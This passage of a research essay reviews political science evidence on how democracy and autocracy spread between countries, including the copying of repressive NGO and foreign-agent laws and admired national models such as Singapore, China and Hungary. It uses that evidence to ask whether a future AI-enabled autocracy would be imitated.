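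Emulation is also hard to separate from inducement among allies. *The contagion of democracy through international networks* finds that democracy spreads through alliances, and that allies influence each other directly only if they have promised to defend each other. It explains this by suggesting that allied elites come to share ideas about which regimes are desirable. But a country that relies on others for its defence also has good reason to please them, which would make this inducement as much as emulation.

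### Shocks first, then diffusion

Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) pose the most serious challenge to these findings in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*. They object that most earlier studies measure whether a country's neighbours are democracies, not whether they recently became democracies. Under the first measure, Mexico's democratization in 2000 counts as diffusion from the United States, which had been a democracy for about two centuries. Long-standing democratic neighbours may well help a country democratize, but they cannot explain why many countries democratize in the same few years.

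Houle and colleagues explain the timing by economic crises, which weaken autocrats by leaving them less money for allies and police. These crises cluster strongly among neighbouring countries. An autocracy had an 8% chance of being in a growth crisis if none of its neighbours were in one, 41% if some were, and 68% if all were. Latin American governments had borrowed heavily in the 1970s and could not refinance their debts when US interest rates rose. The region had twelve transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986.

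The researchers therefore split regime change into two steps, the fall of an autocracy and the choice of what replaces it. Their data cover 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. Low growth made a fall more likely, while neighbouring democracies, whether new or old, had no measurable effect. Neighbours did affect what replaced a fallen autocracy. On average, almost 25% of fallen autocracies became democracies, but the figure was about 50% if half of a country's neighbours had democratized in the previous year. This effect faded quickly and was no longer significant when the researchers counted changes over the previous two or three years.

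Political collapse can also cause a recession, so the researchers repeated the test using rainfall, which affects growth in agricultural economies but which no government controls. Autocracies were again more likely to fall after bad years, and neighbours again affected only what replaced them.

In an average year, about 8% of autocracies fell and roughly 2% became democracies. Even if half of an autocracy's neighbours had just democratized, its chance of becoming a democracy that year would rise only to about 4%, because its regime would probably survive.

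The evidence that diffusion does not bring autocracies down is weaker than the evidence that crises do. When Houle and colleagues ignored the two steps and asked what made democratization more likely, recent regime changes among neighbours had a slightly larger estimated effect than the neighbours' level of democracy. The estimate for recent changes was less certain because neighbours seldom change regime. The researchers also counted any irregular change of leader as the fall of an autocracy, even if one general had replaced another. This measure could obscure an effect of foreign examples on real changes of regime.

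*Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), the published version of the study, adds international political shocks to the economic ones and concludes that diffusion plays "only a highly conditional role". A follow-up article, *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization*, cites work by Brancati and Lucardi, who found no support for the idea that pro-democracy protests spread from country to country. Many researchers had assumed that democracy spreads through the diffusion of such protests.

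The two-step theory suggests that an AI autocracy's example would rarely bring down a foreign government but could influence what replaced one that fell. The danger would be greatest if many governments fell at once, for instance because AI had put large numbers of people out of work. New rulers would then be looking for a model, and an AI autocracy that had survived the same crisis would be an obvious one. The theory does not cover sitting autocrats, who can add AI to their existing systems without any collapse.

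### The role of great powers

Countries can also change regime together because a great power has changed which regimes it will tolerate. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that richer countries are more likely to be democracies, but that the strength of this effect depends on which powers dominate the international order. Great powers prefer friendly regimes in smaller countries and help keep them in power. After 1815, Austria, Prussia and Russia opposed liberal revolutions in much of Europe. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union upheld communist governments and the United States often supported anti-communist dictators. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments had less reason to support such dictators.

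In this account, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia need not have imitated one another to democratize within a year of each other. Houle and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Boix and Susan Stokes that Eastern Europe's communist regimes would probably have fallen before 1989 without the threat of a Soviet invasion. They also cite Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, who found that military coups between 1945 and 2005 tended to lead to democracy only after the Cold War. By then, officers who seized power faced a world dominated by democracies.

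Great-power order cannot explain everything, since neighbours still influenced what replaced a fallen autocracy when Houle and colleagues added Gunitsky's periods of pro-democratic shocks to their model. But great-power order makes the influence of an AI superpower much harder to study than that of an AI-enabled middling power. If Singapore became an AI autocracy and others followed, they would probably be copying it. If China did, smaller countries might follow because they admired it, because it protected them, or because the United States could no longer protect them. *International Influence*, a chapter by Coppedge, Edgell and colleagues (2022) that uses V-Dem's data, accordingly treats outside shocks separately from influence through networks of neighbours, allies, and former colonies and their colonizers.

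### Whether success matters

None of the estimates so far takes account of whether the country being copied was doing well. The closest test is Michael Miller's *Democracy by Example?* (2016), which used data on 172 countries from 1820 to 2010 to measure how closely democracy and economic growth went together across the world at different times. Democracy spread more when democracies were growing faster than autocracies, and this accounts for a major part of its advance since 1820.

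The result supports the idea that regimes spread because they appear to work. It doesn't prove that foreign elites were learning from growth figures, since prosperous democracies can also afford more aid and larger armies. It also doesn't directly show that autocracy spreads when autocracies prosper. By Miller's measure, a boom in the autocracies would slow the spread of democracy, but that could happen without any existing democracy falling.

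Researchers have tested only indirectly whether the economic success of autocracies spreads autocracy. Abramson and Montero model elites who can choose autocracy if autocracies grow faster, but they infer the elites' beliefs from those choices. Gunitsky's estimates for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union concern power rather than prosperity. None of these studies tests whether democracies near a booming autocracy, or similar to it, are more likely to fall than other democracies.

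A single successful AI autocracy would also make little difference to a worldwide comparison. If one of today's 92 autocracies grew by 6% a year instead of 2%, the unweighted average growth rate of autocracies would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. For that country's growth to sway foreign leaders, they would have to pay far more attention to it than to the other 91. They might do so if they saw it as a new kind of regime.

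### Moves towards autocracy

The table shows how each of the main studies treats changes in the direction that matters for an AI autocracy.

| Study | What the researchers tried to explain | Treatment of moves towards autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brinks and Coppedge | Yearly changes in democracy score | Assumed to spread in the same way as moves towards democracy |
| Leeson and Dean | Four-year changes in democracy score | Assumed to spread in the same way |
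| Gleditsch and Ward | Transitions in both directions | Estimated separately, but without the effect of a neighbour's turn to autocracy |
| Goldring and Greitens | Breakdown and democratization of autocracies | Not covered |
| Houle and colleagues | Fall of autocracies and what replaces them | Covered only where one autocracy replaces another |
| Miller | Spread of democracy | No separate result |

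Assuming that regime change spreads the same way toward autocracy as toward democracy greatly affects the results. Brinks and Coppedge simulated a row of sixteen states, three of them full democracies and the rest harsh autocracies, and let each state influence those nearest to it. All sixteen converged over time on a middling score. The published graph shows the autocracies improving but, for clarity, omits the decline of the three democracies. That decline follows from a coefficient estimated with data from the third wave, when democracy was gaining ground in most of the world.

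Autocracy might spread more easily than democracy because, as Houle and colleagues point out, a small elite can end a democracy on its own, while democratization usually requires both public pressure and rulers who give way. Autocrats also learn from democratization abroad how to resist it. A study that combines the two directions may therefore overstate the spread of democracy and understate that of autocracy. But Leeson and Dean note that some routes may lead only towards democracy. A government that limits its own power may attract investors from neighbouring countries and so push those countries to do the same. Bodies such as the European Union also make democracy a condition of membership. The investment route could change if investors came to prefer an AI autocracy.

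Gleditsch and Ward provide the best evidence on the fall of democracies. They found that a democracy was less likely to become an autocracy if more of its neighbours were democracies, although one sentence in the article mistakenly has this the other way round. In the model's units, this effect was between about half and three-quarters as large as the effect of democratic neighbours on autocracies, and for 1951 to 1998 it was only just significant. The share of democracies worldwide had no clear effect on whether democracies survived. Having autocratic neighbours therefore seems dangerous for a democracy, but Gleditsch and Ward did not test whether it is more dangerous when one of those neighbours has only just become an autocracy.

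Military coups end many democracies, and they cluster too. But the apparent contagion of coups largely disappears once researchers allow for common shocks.

Recent work has begun to look at the spread of autocracy more directly. Randahl's simulation model estimates gains and losses in democracy separately and lets both depend on recent changes in the region and the world. It deliberately leaves out economic conditions, so its regional effects could include the effects of shared crises. Selvik and Schmotz, in *The International Diffusion of Democratic Backsliding*, start from the observations that countries losing democracy form clusters and that their leaders seek to cooperate. Copying could explain both observations, but so could similar leaders coming to power separately and then becoming friends. Mustillo, Pagés and Harden, in *Inferring Global Networks of Democratic Policy Diffusion*,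 a conference paper from April 2026, use V-Dem's data to work out which countries lead and which follow. Their method could help identify autocratic exemplars, but so far they have applied it only to democratic reforms.

None of these regressions can separate emulation from the other ways regime change spreads. Brinks and Coppedge say their data cannot distinguish a government that copies its neighbour from one that gives in to its pressure, and Leeson and Dean say much the same. Miller's link to growth suggests learning, and Li Peng's remarks show that rulers watch distant regimes that resemble their own, but neither shows a country freely choosing to copy another.

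Another problem is that the scores would register a democracy becoming an AI-enabled autocracy, but not an existing autocracy becoming one. A government rated −7 that replaced its informers and riot police with AI would still be rated −7, so none of these regressions would detect the change.

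## Copying repressive laws and tactics

Laws show some of the changes that democracy scores miss. Researchers have documented the copying of repressive laws better than any other kind of emulation among autocrats, because laws are published and dated, and their wording can be compared. When an autocracy bans its charities from taking foreign money, for example, researchers can check the text against earlier bans abroad.

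Much of this research concerns restrictions on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as human rights groups and election monitors. Rulers have reason to restrict these groups because they can expose a government's abuses or help protesters organise. But countries that pass laws restricting NGOs tend to receive less foreign aid afterwards, which gives rulers a reason to hesitate.

### Threats and examples

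Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, recorded eleven types of legal restriction on NGOs in 96 countries between 1992 and 2016. The average number per country rose at least fourfold in autocracies and in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. In democracies it rose from 0.47 to 1.47. The growth of NGOs was levelling off as the restrictions multiplied, so it does not explain the increase.

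The researchers tested two explanations. Governments might learn from threats, by restricting NGOs when they see mass protests in nearby countries. Or they might learn from examples, by restricting NGOs when they see nearby governments do so. In simplified form, the main test is

expected number of restrictions = exp(a + b × average number in the region a year earlier + c × size of protests in the region a year earlier + other factors)

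Each additional restriction in the regional average was associated with twice as many restrictions in the country itself, or 1.5 times as many when the average covered all countries within 950 kilometres instead of a fixed region. The size of protests abroad made no measurable difference under either definition. Large anti-government strikes abroad did, but only under the 950-kilometre definition.

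Glasius and colleagues also tested whether governments copy particular rules. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much a country's yearly rate of adopting a rule rises when another 10% of its neighbours have it.

| Rule | Countries that adopted it | Neighbours = same region | Neighbours = within 950 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special registration rules for foreign-funded NGOs | 34 | 30% | 17% (weak evidence) |
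| Government approval for foreign funding | 20 | 32% (could be chance) | 24% (weak evidence) |
| Limits on political activity by foreign-funded NGOs | 19 | 63% | 8% (could be chance) |

These figures probably overstate the copying. The main test has no country fixed effects, so a shared legal tradition could make neighbours' laws look contagious. The test of particular rules assumes that the underlying rate of adoption stayed constant, so a worldwide turn against NGOs would look like regional copying. Its results also did not hold in a version where influence faded gradually with distance.

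The result on threats is not conclusive either. The researchers measured a threat by attendance at the largest demonstration, so a march that achieved nothing counted the same as one of equal size that drove out a president. They also looked for a response only in the following year, but legislation can take longer. GIGA's research network page, *International Diffusion and Cooperation of Authoritarian Regimes*, summarises a study by Maria Josua that supports both explanations. Arab governments first passed anti-terrorism laws after attacks at home and in response to regional examples. After the uprisings of 2011, they rewrote those laws because they feared protests.

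### Clauses that travelled

The best evidence in the NGO study is the text of the laws. Glasius and colleagues read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa and found that 20 contained provisions closely resembling those in other countries' laws.

Bahrain's 1989 law banned associations from receiving money from abroad. It also required them to get official permission to join a foreign organisation or send money out of the country, but not to send books and leaflets. Oman's law of 2000 and later laws in Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates contain the same ban, permissions and exception. Governments could easily think of banning foreign money independently, but they are unlikely to have each thought of the exception for books and leaflets.

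Yemen's rules of 2001 and Egypt's of 2002 both set out, in five consecutive articles, how a foreign NGO gets permission to work in the country, with the same deadlines of 15 and 60 days. Yemen almost certainly copied Egypt, because Egypt's parliament had already passed an almost identical law in 1999, which a court struck down on procedural grounds. A researcher who relied on adoption dates would have wrongly concluded that Egypt copied Yemen.

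A third chain is less convincing. Uganda gave a government board wide powers over NGOs in 2008, and Ethiopia, Zambia, Rwanda and Kenya set up similar bodies over the next five years. But the laws are worded differently, and features such as compulsory annual reports are so common that several governments could have thought of them independently.

Most governments combined foreign clauses with local ones, and none copied a whole law. Ethiopia, for example, borrowed from both Egypt and Uganda. The trend did not start with a great power. Bangladesh, Nepal and Bolivia were among the early adopters, and Brazil, Russia, India and China came later. Other governments could therefore copy the methods of a middling AI autocracy even if few people abroad admired the country.

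Glasius and colleagues think governments were mainly learning what they could get away with. Most preferred discreet measures. By 2016, 61% of the countries had made registration burdensome, but blanket bans on foreign funding were rare. Each government's restrictions made the next government's look more normal, which is what Ambrosio means by appropriateness. If AI-enabled repression spread in the same way, the treatment of the first few imitators would matter a great deal, because later ones would use it to judge what consequences they would face.

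### What text-matching software can show

Lemon and Antonov (2020), in *Authoritarian legal harmonization in the post-Soviet space*, used software to compare 34 laws and decrees from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The laws dealt with public assembly, civil society and political participation. Those on extremism, terrorism and police surveillance had the most in common, and governments in the region use all three kinds against political opponents. Russia usually, but not always, adopted its law first.

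According to Lemon's figures, reported by Goble (2019), Kyrgyzstan copied 79% of its counter-terrorism legislation word for word from Russia's and Tajikistan copied 56%, while Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan copied only 4 to 5%. All four countries were once Soviet republics, so a shared legal heritage cannot explain the difference. Lemon and Antonov point out that Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are the poorest of the four and depend on Russia for trade and security.

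Such dependence makes it less clear that the copying was voluntary. The two governments may have wanted to please Russia or simply lacked the staff to draft their own laws. According to Fergana's *40% of Kyrgyz draft laws copy and paste from Russian legislation*, journalists found that almost all Kyrgyz deputies who propose laws sometimes paste in Russian text. One former deputy defended the practice, saying that members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, need identical laws. A parliament that borrows Russian wording for all sorts of laws will also borrow it for repressive ones, even if it decided on its own to repress.

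The text may also come from a third source, the assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (an association of former Soviet republics). The assembly has adopted more than 650 model laws for member states to use. Lemon and Antonov examine its role in spreading repressive laws. Helwig (2023), in *The Impact of the Commonwealth of Independent States on Legal Harmonization*, tested its influence on a non-repressive subject, forest management. Armenia's forest code resembled the assembly's model, but Helwig called the resemblance coincidental and attributed it to other bodies, such as the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Russia's code did seem to draw partly on the model.

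### Russia's foreign-agent law

Russia's foreign-agent law of July 2012 is the best-known example of a repressive law that other countries have copied. It required NGOs that received foreign money and took part in political activity to register as "foreign agents", a term that recalled Stalin's purges. The law followed mass protests over a rigged parliamentary election. Golos, an election-monitoring group with American funding, had helped document the fraud.

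The Russian government compared its foreign agent law to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. But Zavyalova and Hartwell, in *Autocracy Is on the Move and Becoming More Resilient*, point out that Russia's law did not clearly define political activity or require any link between that activity and the foreign money. Russia extended the law to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals in 2019. Since July 2022, the authorities have been able to apply the "foreign agent" label to anyone they consider under foreign influence, with or without foreign money.

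Hall thinks Russia's NGO law probably spread to Azerbaijan in 2013, Tajikistan in 2014, Kazakhstan in 2016, and Ukraine and China in 2017, because all five restricted NGOs after Russia did. The timing is weak evidence that they copied Russia. Azerbaijan already had a restrictive NGO law in 2009, and Hall criticises other researchers for assuming that states must have learned from each other if they act alike within a short time.

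The more recent cases are clearer. Just Security's *Distorted Laws on “Foreign Agents” Threaten Democracy* reports that Nicaragua passed a foreign-agent law in 2020, and that Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and Venezuela passed similar laws in 2024. Slovakia and El Salvador followed in the first half of 2025. El Salvador's government introduced its bill in 2021, shelved it under strong international pressure, then revived it and passed it quickly. Slovakia's drafters first replaced the words "foreign agents" with a label about lobbying, then dropped that label too.

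Kyrgyzstan's foreign agent law is the most obvious copy of Russia's. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's shadow over Georgia and Kyrgyzstan's foreign agent laws* (2024) reports that Nadira Narmatova, a deputy loyal to the government, copied large parts of the bill from the Russian text and changed "Russian Federation" to "Kyrgyz Republic". There is no hard evidence that Russia directed the Kyrgyz or Georgian law. But Just Security notes that shortly before the Kyrgyz law passed, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, spoke of "preventive measures" against pro-Western NGOs in Central Asia, so Russian pressure may have played some part.

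In Georgia, the law's foreign origin became a political problem. Opponents called it "the Russian law" and said it would end the country's chances of joining the European Union. Mass protests forced the ruling party, Georgian Dream, to withdraw its first bill, but the party passed a new one in May 2024 over the president's veto. A few months later, days before a parliamentary election, the authorities used it to raid NGOs sympathetic to the opposition. Zavyalova and Hartwell argue that Georgian Dream is doing in a short time what took Russia a decade. Imitators can move faster than the country they copy because they know which steps worked.

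### Cause or symptom

In his Kyiv Independent article, Peter Leonard argues that the Georgian and Kyrgyz laws result from authoritarianism rather than fuel it. In January 2024, three months before Kyrgyzstan's president signed the law, police there raided an investigative news outlet and arrested 11 journalists. The government evidently did not need a foreign-agent law to silence its critics. If Russia had never passed one, the Kyrgyz government would probably have found another way to put pressure on NGOs.

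This objection also affects the statistics. Glasius and colleagues controlled for autocracy only as a yes-or-no variable, so if several hybrid regimes became harsher at the same time, each for its own reasons, they would look like imitators.

However, a law can start as a symptom of repression and later cause more of it. Georgian Dream had been weakening checks on its power for years before 2024, but that year's law gave it a way to go after NGOs just before an election. El Salvador's law helped to drive many of the remaining human rights defenders and journalists out of the country. Russia's example showed these governments a method that looked legal and that other governments had tolerated, but it probably did little to make them want to repress their critics.

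### Learning from failure

Tactics are harder to trace than laws because officials seldom publish their plans for dispersing protesters. Hall used news reports, earlier research and anonymous interviews with experts to study how rulers in Belarus, Russia, Moldova and Ukraine learn these tactics.

Belarus provides some of the most detailed evidence. In 2000, Serbian protesters who brought down Slobodan Milošević chanted that President Alyaksandr Lukashenka of Belarus would be next. Similar uprisings, known as the colour revolutions, followed in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. In 2005 the Belarusian security service compiled a dossier on them, partly from information gathered by the country's embassy in Kyiv. Even so, the authorities let about 10,000 protesters set up a camp in central Minsk in 2006, and had to use so much force to clear it that Western governments increased their sanctions.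 In 2010 the police made arrests before a crowd could settle. According to Hall, Russia then used Belarusian methods against its own protests in 2011 and 2012.

Hall concludes that these regimes share knowledge without much hierarchy, and that Russia learns from smaller neighbours as well as teaching them. The regimes also take ideas from democracies. One interviewee said that Russia first copied Germany's electoral system, then kept changing it to make sure the government won.

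Rulers can learn more easily from other regimes' failures than from their successes, because everyone notices when a ruler falls, but they can draw the wrong lesson. Viktor Yanukovych, who became president of Ukraine in 2010, believed that an earlier president, Leonid Kuchma, had lost control in 2004 by tolerating rival factions. He shut rival factions out, and they helped to depose him after the Euromaidan protests began in 2013. During the protests, his government passed repressive laws copied from Belarus and Russia, but he fell soon afterwards. The laws had worked in countries where one leader controlled the elite, and no leader had that control in Ukraine.

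If an AI autocracy collapsed, rulers elsewhere might likewise study what went wrong and try to build a version without the same fault.

A review of Hall's book for the academic website H-Soz-Kult praises the research but finds serious flaws in its method. The reviewer doubts that officials learned from each other merely because they had the opportunity, and complains that Hall often writes "it is likely that" on the basis of anecdotes. The reviewer also objects to grouping Ukraine and Moldova with Russia and Belarus, since governments in the first two have generally changed through free elections.

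In one of Hall's examples, Belarus tightened controls on internet access a week after the head of the presidential administration visited China and met Communist Party officials. A week is very little time to prepare legislation, so Belarus had probably decided on it before the trip. Hall admits that describing these networks involves guesswork, and suspects that most learning happens where no information is available. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove. The evidence from Minsk is stronger because the police changed their tactics after a documented failure, though the regime was mainly learning from its own mistakes.

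### Survival before ideology

Other research supports the view that autocrats copy each other mostly to stay in power. *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation*, edited by Bank and Weyland (2019) and first published as a journal issue in 2017, finds that today's autocrats pursue practical interests more than ideological missions. Their links with each other serve mainly to protect them from Western efforts to promote democracy. GIGA's network, to which both editors belonged, reached the same conclusion but noted exceptions, such as fascism, communism and the left-wing Bolivarian movement that Hugo Chávez led from Venezuela. Christian von Soest wrote in 2015 that autocracy promotion, where it happens at all, is "more opportunistic than strategic".

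The Gulf monarchies' behaviour in 2011 supports this view. *Dictators don't necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies* (Kuntz and Odinius, 2015) found that these monarchies defended other rulers when an uprising might spread to their own countries. They sent security forces to Bahrain, gave money to poorer monarchies and invited Jordan and Morocco to join their regional organisation. But they eased Yemen's president out of office, backed the intervention in Libya and turned against Syria's government. Those three countries were republics, so the monarchs had less to fear from the uprisings there and could use the unrest to gain influence.

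The H-Soz-Kult reviewer argues that Russia lost much of its standing as a role model when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Georgia and Kyrgyzstan still copied its foreign-agent law two years later, which suggests that they wanted a useful tool and did not much mind where it came from. Bader and Loughlin, however, argue that political scientists tend to associate soft power with liberal countries and so have underestimated the appeal of autocracies.

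Because today's autocrats have no common mission, Bank and Weyland did not expect democracy to collapse as it had between the wars. That forecast looks less reliable in the current wave of autocratization. Rulers can damage democracy in many countries at once without a common ideology, whether they copy each other's methods or act separately. But rulers who copied an AI autocracy for practical reasons would have little loyalty to it or to one another.

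### Who the adopters were

Most governments that copied repressive laws were already autocratic or becoming so. *The common space of neo-authoritarianism in post-Soviet Eurasia* (Antonov and Galushko, 2018) covers four countries. It describes Russia, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan as entrenched autocracies and Kyrgyzstan as a country where democracy was declining. Glasius and colleagues found that autocracies had 1.6 to 1.7 times as many restrictions as otherwise similar countries.

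Democracies also restricted NGOs, but the rise in their average is misleading because the data exclude democracies that never passed any restrictions. Democracies that passed restrictions did not necessarily become less democratic overall. South Africa made registration burdensome and remained a democracy, and the United States has special registration rules for foreign-funded groups.

The evidence is therefore much more relevant to how existing autocracies become more repressive than to how democracies fall. Even for autocracies, it may make copying an AI autocracy look too easy, because a legislator can adapt a foreign law quickly, while a working AI system needs computing power, engineers and data.

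The record is somewhat reassuring for secure democracies, but it doesn't prove they are safe. Countries between secure democracy and autocracy have more to fear. When Georgia's government passed its copied law, voters could still have removed that government from office. The law helped it act against its critics before voters had the chance.

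## Copying a whole national model: Singapore, China, Hungary and El Salvador

Governments can copy a single law or police tactic from abroad, but some leaders say they admire another country's whole system. Over the past few decades, Singapore, China, Hungary and El Salvador have all attracted foreign politicians who wanted their own countries to be more like them. These four are the closest modern counterparts to an admired AI autocracy. Most of their admirers took policies, slogans or advice but kept the same type of government, sometimes because it was already an autocracy. No democracy has clearly become an autocracy by following one of the four, though Poland went part of the way.

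### Singapore and its students

Singapore became one of the richest countries in the world under the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959. Crime and corruption are rare, and opposition parties win seats but have never come close to power. Singapore is an obvious country to study for a ruler who wants growth without losing office.

Chinese officials have studied Singapore's model for more than thirty years. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, praised Singapore's social order and urged officials to learn from it and do better. Tens of thousands of Chinese officials have since taken courses there. China also borrowed some policies. In 1991 Shanghai introduced a compulsory savings fund for housing that resembled Singapore's provident fund, and other Chinese cities followed. In 1994 the two governments began to build an industrial park in Suzhou, using Singaporean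 planners and administrative methods. The park struggled at first, partly because the city was promoting its own rival park, and Singapore gave up its majority stake in 2001.

Singapore showed Chinese leaders that a country could grow rich without its ruling party losing power. China's regime is not a copy of Singapore's, since the Communist Party had ruled China since 1949 and did not adopt Singapore's multiparty elections. But if Singapore's example encouraged Chinese leaders to keep the regime they had, it mattered a good deal, even though it would not appear in a count of new autocracies.

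Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, has also long held up Singapore as an example. In 2008 his government set up a single agency to deal with investors, modelled partly on Singapore's Economic Development Board. Rwanda has grown quickly and is known for clean streets and efficient offices, but income per head is still less than a fiftieth of Singapore's. Here too the autocracy came before the copying, since Kagame's movement took power by winning a civil war in 1994. Rwanda's autocracy is also much harsher than Singapore's. Officials credited Kagame with 99% of the vote in 2024, whereas Singapore's ruling party won about 66% in 2025.

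### China's vague appeal

China has more to show than Singapore because it is much larger. Bader and Loughlin list the achievements that its government advertises abroad, including poverty reduction, rapid growth, resilience in the 2008 financial crisis and a lead in green technology. Yet Chinese leaders do not ask other countries to copy their political system. They officially hold that democracy takes different forms and that each people should choose its own path.

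It is also unclear what copying China would involve. Bader and Loughlin cite Obert Hodzi and John Åberg, who argued in 2020 that China's example attracts foreign elites mostly because it is vague enough for them to interpret as they like. A finance minister can use it to justify state-owned banks and new railways, while a president near the end of a final term can use it to argue that strong leaders need more time in office.

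Elsje Fourie, a development specialist, has studied Kenya and Ethiopia more closely than any other African cases. Kenya's planners deliberately emulated several Asian countries, not just China, in their long-term plan, Vision 2030. Two years after launching the plan, Kenya adopted a constitution that strengthened the courts and reduced the president's power. The government had copied Asian economic planning while the country's political system moved away from autocracy.

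Ethiopia looks more like a follower. Meles Zenawi, who led the country until 2012, combined state-led growth with control by one coalition, and spoke openly of learning from East Asia. But the coalition had seized power in 1991, long before people talked of a China model, and Meles also drew on South Korea and Taiwan. The economy grew fast for more than a decade, but the coalition did not secure the kind of hold on power that China's Communist Party has. After years of protest, a new prime minister took over in 2018 and dissolved the coalition, and civil war broke out in 2020.

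These meagre results fit the view that today's autocracies have no new ideology to offer, which Bader and Loughlin attribute partly to Jason Brownlee, a political scientist who wrote in 2017 about the limited reach of authoritarian powers. An AI autocracy might be innovative without having its own ideology, and this view does not settle whether novelty alone would be enough for other countries to copy it.

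### Changed opinions and unchanged regimes

Chinese broadcasters can persuade many foreigners, at least briefly, that China's political system is better than America's. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the “China Model” is Superior* (2025), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues showed survey participants in 19 countries on six continents real videos from the two governments' foreign media. The news site Domino Theory reports that 6,276 people took part. One group watched Chinese videos, another watched American ones, a third watched some of each, and a control group watched nature films.

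In *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023), 54% of people who had watched the Chinese videos preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 16% of the control group. The American videos raised support for the American system by only eight percentage points, perhaps because most people already preferred it. People who watched both kinds moved towards China, but less than those who watched only the Chinese videos.

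The jump from 16% to 54% probably makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Mattingly and colleagues describe the average respondent as moving from a slight preference for the American model to a slight preference for the Chinese one. Because the six-point answer scale had no midpoint, even that small move counted as switching sides.

Some of those who preferred the Chinese system may not have known they were choosing an autocracy. In the control group, 43% thought China had a democratic political system, 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech, and 25% thought all adults there voted for the national leader. People in Africa and Latin America were the most likely to favour the Chinese model, while Europeans and North Americans were much less likely to, even after watching the videos.

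Official media can also put people off. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) recruited about 8,600 Americans to use an imitation of TikTok for four minutes. Videos from Chinese state media made them angrier and, if anything, less favourable to China. The least persuasive of these criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Videos by pro-China influencers who declared no link to the state had the opposite effect, and the most persuasive showed modern cities, electric vehicles and infrastructure. An AI autocracy with impressive technology would offer plenty of such material, and foreigners would make the videos to earn advertising money.

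But neither kind of video changed how many people were willing to sign a petition condemning the Tiananmen killings, and the researchers do not know whether the shift in opinion lasted. Mazzocco reports that foreign views of China grew more negative between 2002 and 2022, especially in rich democracies, although China budgeted $6.6 billion for foreign state media in 2009 alone.

Even a lasting shift would not have shown that people wanted such a system at home, because they were choosing between two foreign countries' systems and nobody asked them to give up their own vote.

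### Hungary's followers before the defeat

Hungary is the most relevant of the four for democracies, because Viktor Orbán, as prime minister, weakened its democracy from inside while the country remained a member of the European Union. He won four elections in a row from 2010, and during that time he rewrote the constitution and electoral law, filled the courts with allies and brought most of the media under friendly ownership.

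Poland made the clearest attempt to copy Hungary. In 2011 Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the Law and Justice party, promised that one day there would be "Budapest in Warsaw". His party won both the presidency and parliament in 2015, and within months it had taken control of the constitutional court and the public broadcaster, much as Orbán had. The case meets most of the tests for emulation, since Kaczyński knew about the Hungarian model, declared his aim in advance and then took similar steps in a similar order. But Law and Justice never had the two-thirds majority that allowed Orbán to write a new constitution, and it lost power in the 2023 election.

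American conservatives also studied Hungary. In *What Orban's loss means for far right movements around the world* (Yousef, 2026), Heidi Beirich, who runs a group that campaigns against the far right, says that the Project 2025 policy plan took its ideas on migration, gay and transgender people and the regulation of online hate speech from Orbán. The conservatives' contacts with Hungary are well documented, but the borrowing is less certain. Donald Trump had campaigned against immigration in 2016, years before American conservatives began holding conferences in Budapest.

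Buzogány made the same objection in 2017 to crediting Russia with Hungary's turn away from liberal democracy. Orbán won his first two-thirds majority after a financial crisis and a scandal over a Socialist prime minister who had admitted lying to voters, neither of which involved Vladimir Putin. We should be similarly careful about crediting Orbán with what parties elsewhere did. Many of them wanted strict borders and sympathetic judges anyway, and Hungary gave them a worked example and a place to meet.

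Orbán's government also paid for much of the admiration. *The Last Days of the Danube Institute* (Goodman, 2026) describes a think tank that opened in 2013 with state money and gave fellowships to foreign conservatives. One of these fellows helped to arrange the television host Tucker Carlson's visit in 2021. The British campaigning site Left Foot Forward (2026) reports that the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, which was a training college for Orbán's party and owned a tenth of the national oil company, was funding a conservative foundation in London. Hungary was promoting its own model through payments like these, so it is hard to know how many admirers it would have had without them.

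### When the exemplar fails

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary for democracy campaigners, gives the opposition Tisza party 55.3% of the vote and Orbán's party, Fidesz, 36.7%, down from 54.1% in 2022. Turnout was 79%. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%, helped by electoral rules that favour the largest party and that Orbán had shaped for his own benefit. D-Hub also judges that the AI-made propaganda in Orbán's campaign failed to persuade, and that his opponent, Péter Magyar, turned some of it into jokes.

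Yousef attributes the defeat mainly to a poor economy and corruption. Zoltán Gábor Szűcs-Zágoni, a Hungarian political scientist quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The End of Orbán?*, thinks the regime had been doing badly for at least twelve years, but that European Union money hid this until the payments stopped after 2022. If he is right, the apparent success that foreign admirers studied for a decade depended partly on money from other governments.

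Orbán's defeat offers a rare chance to see how followers react when a model they admire fails, and most of them have explained it away. Rod Dreher, an American writer who had worked with the Danube Institute, conceded that conservatives like himself had "lost a big one", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Orbán’s defeat offers warning signs for Trump allies* (2026) reports. But he blamed three years without growth and indifference to cronyism, not nationalist populism. Matt Schlapp, who chairs the Conservative Political Action Conference, also pointed to the economy and planned to keep working with parties in Poland, Romania, Greece and elsewhere. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation said that nobody serious had thought transatlantic ties depended on Orbán's re-election.

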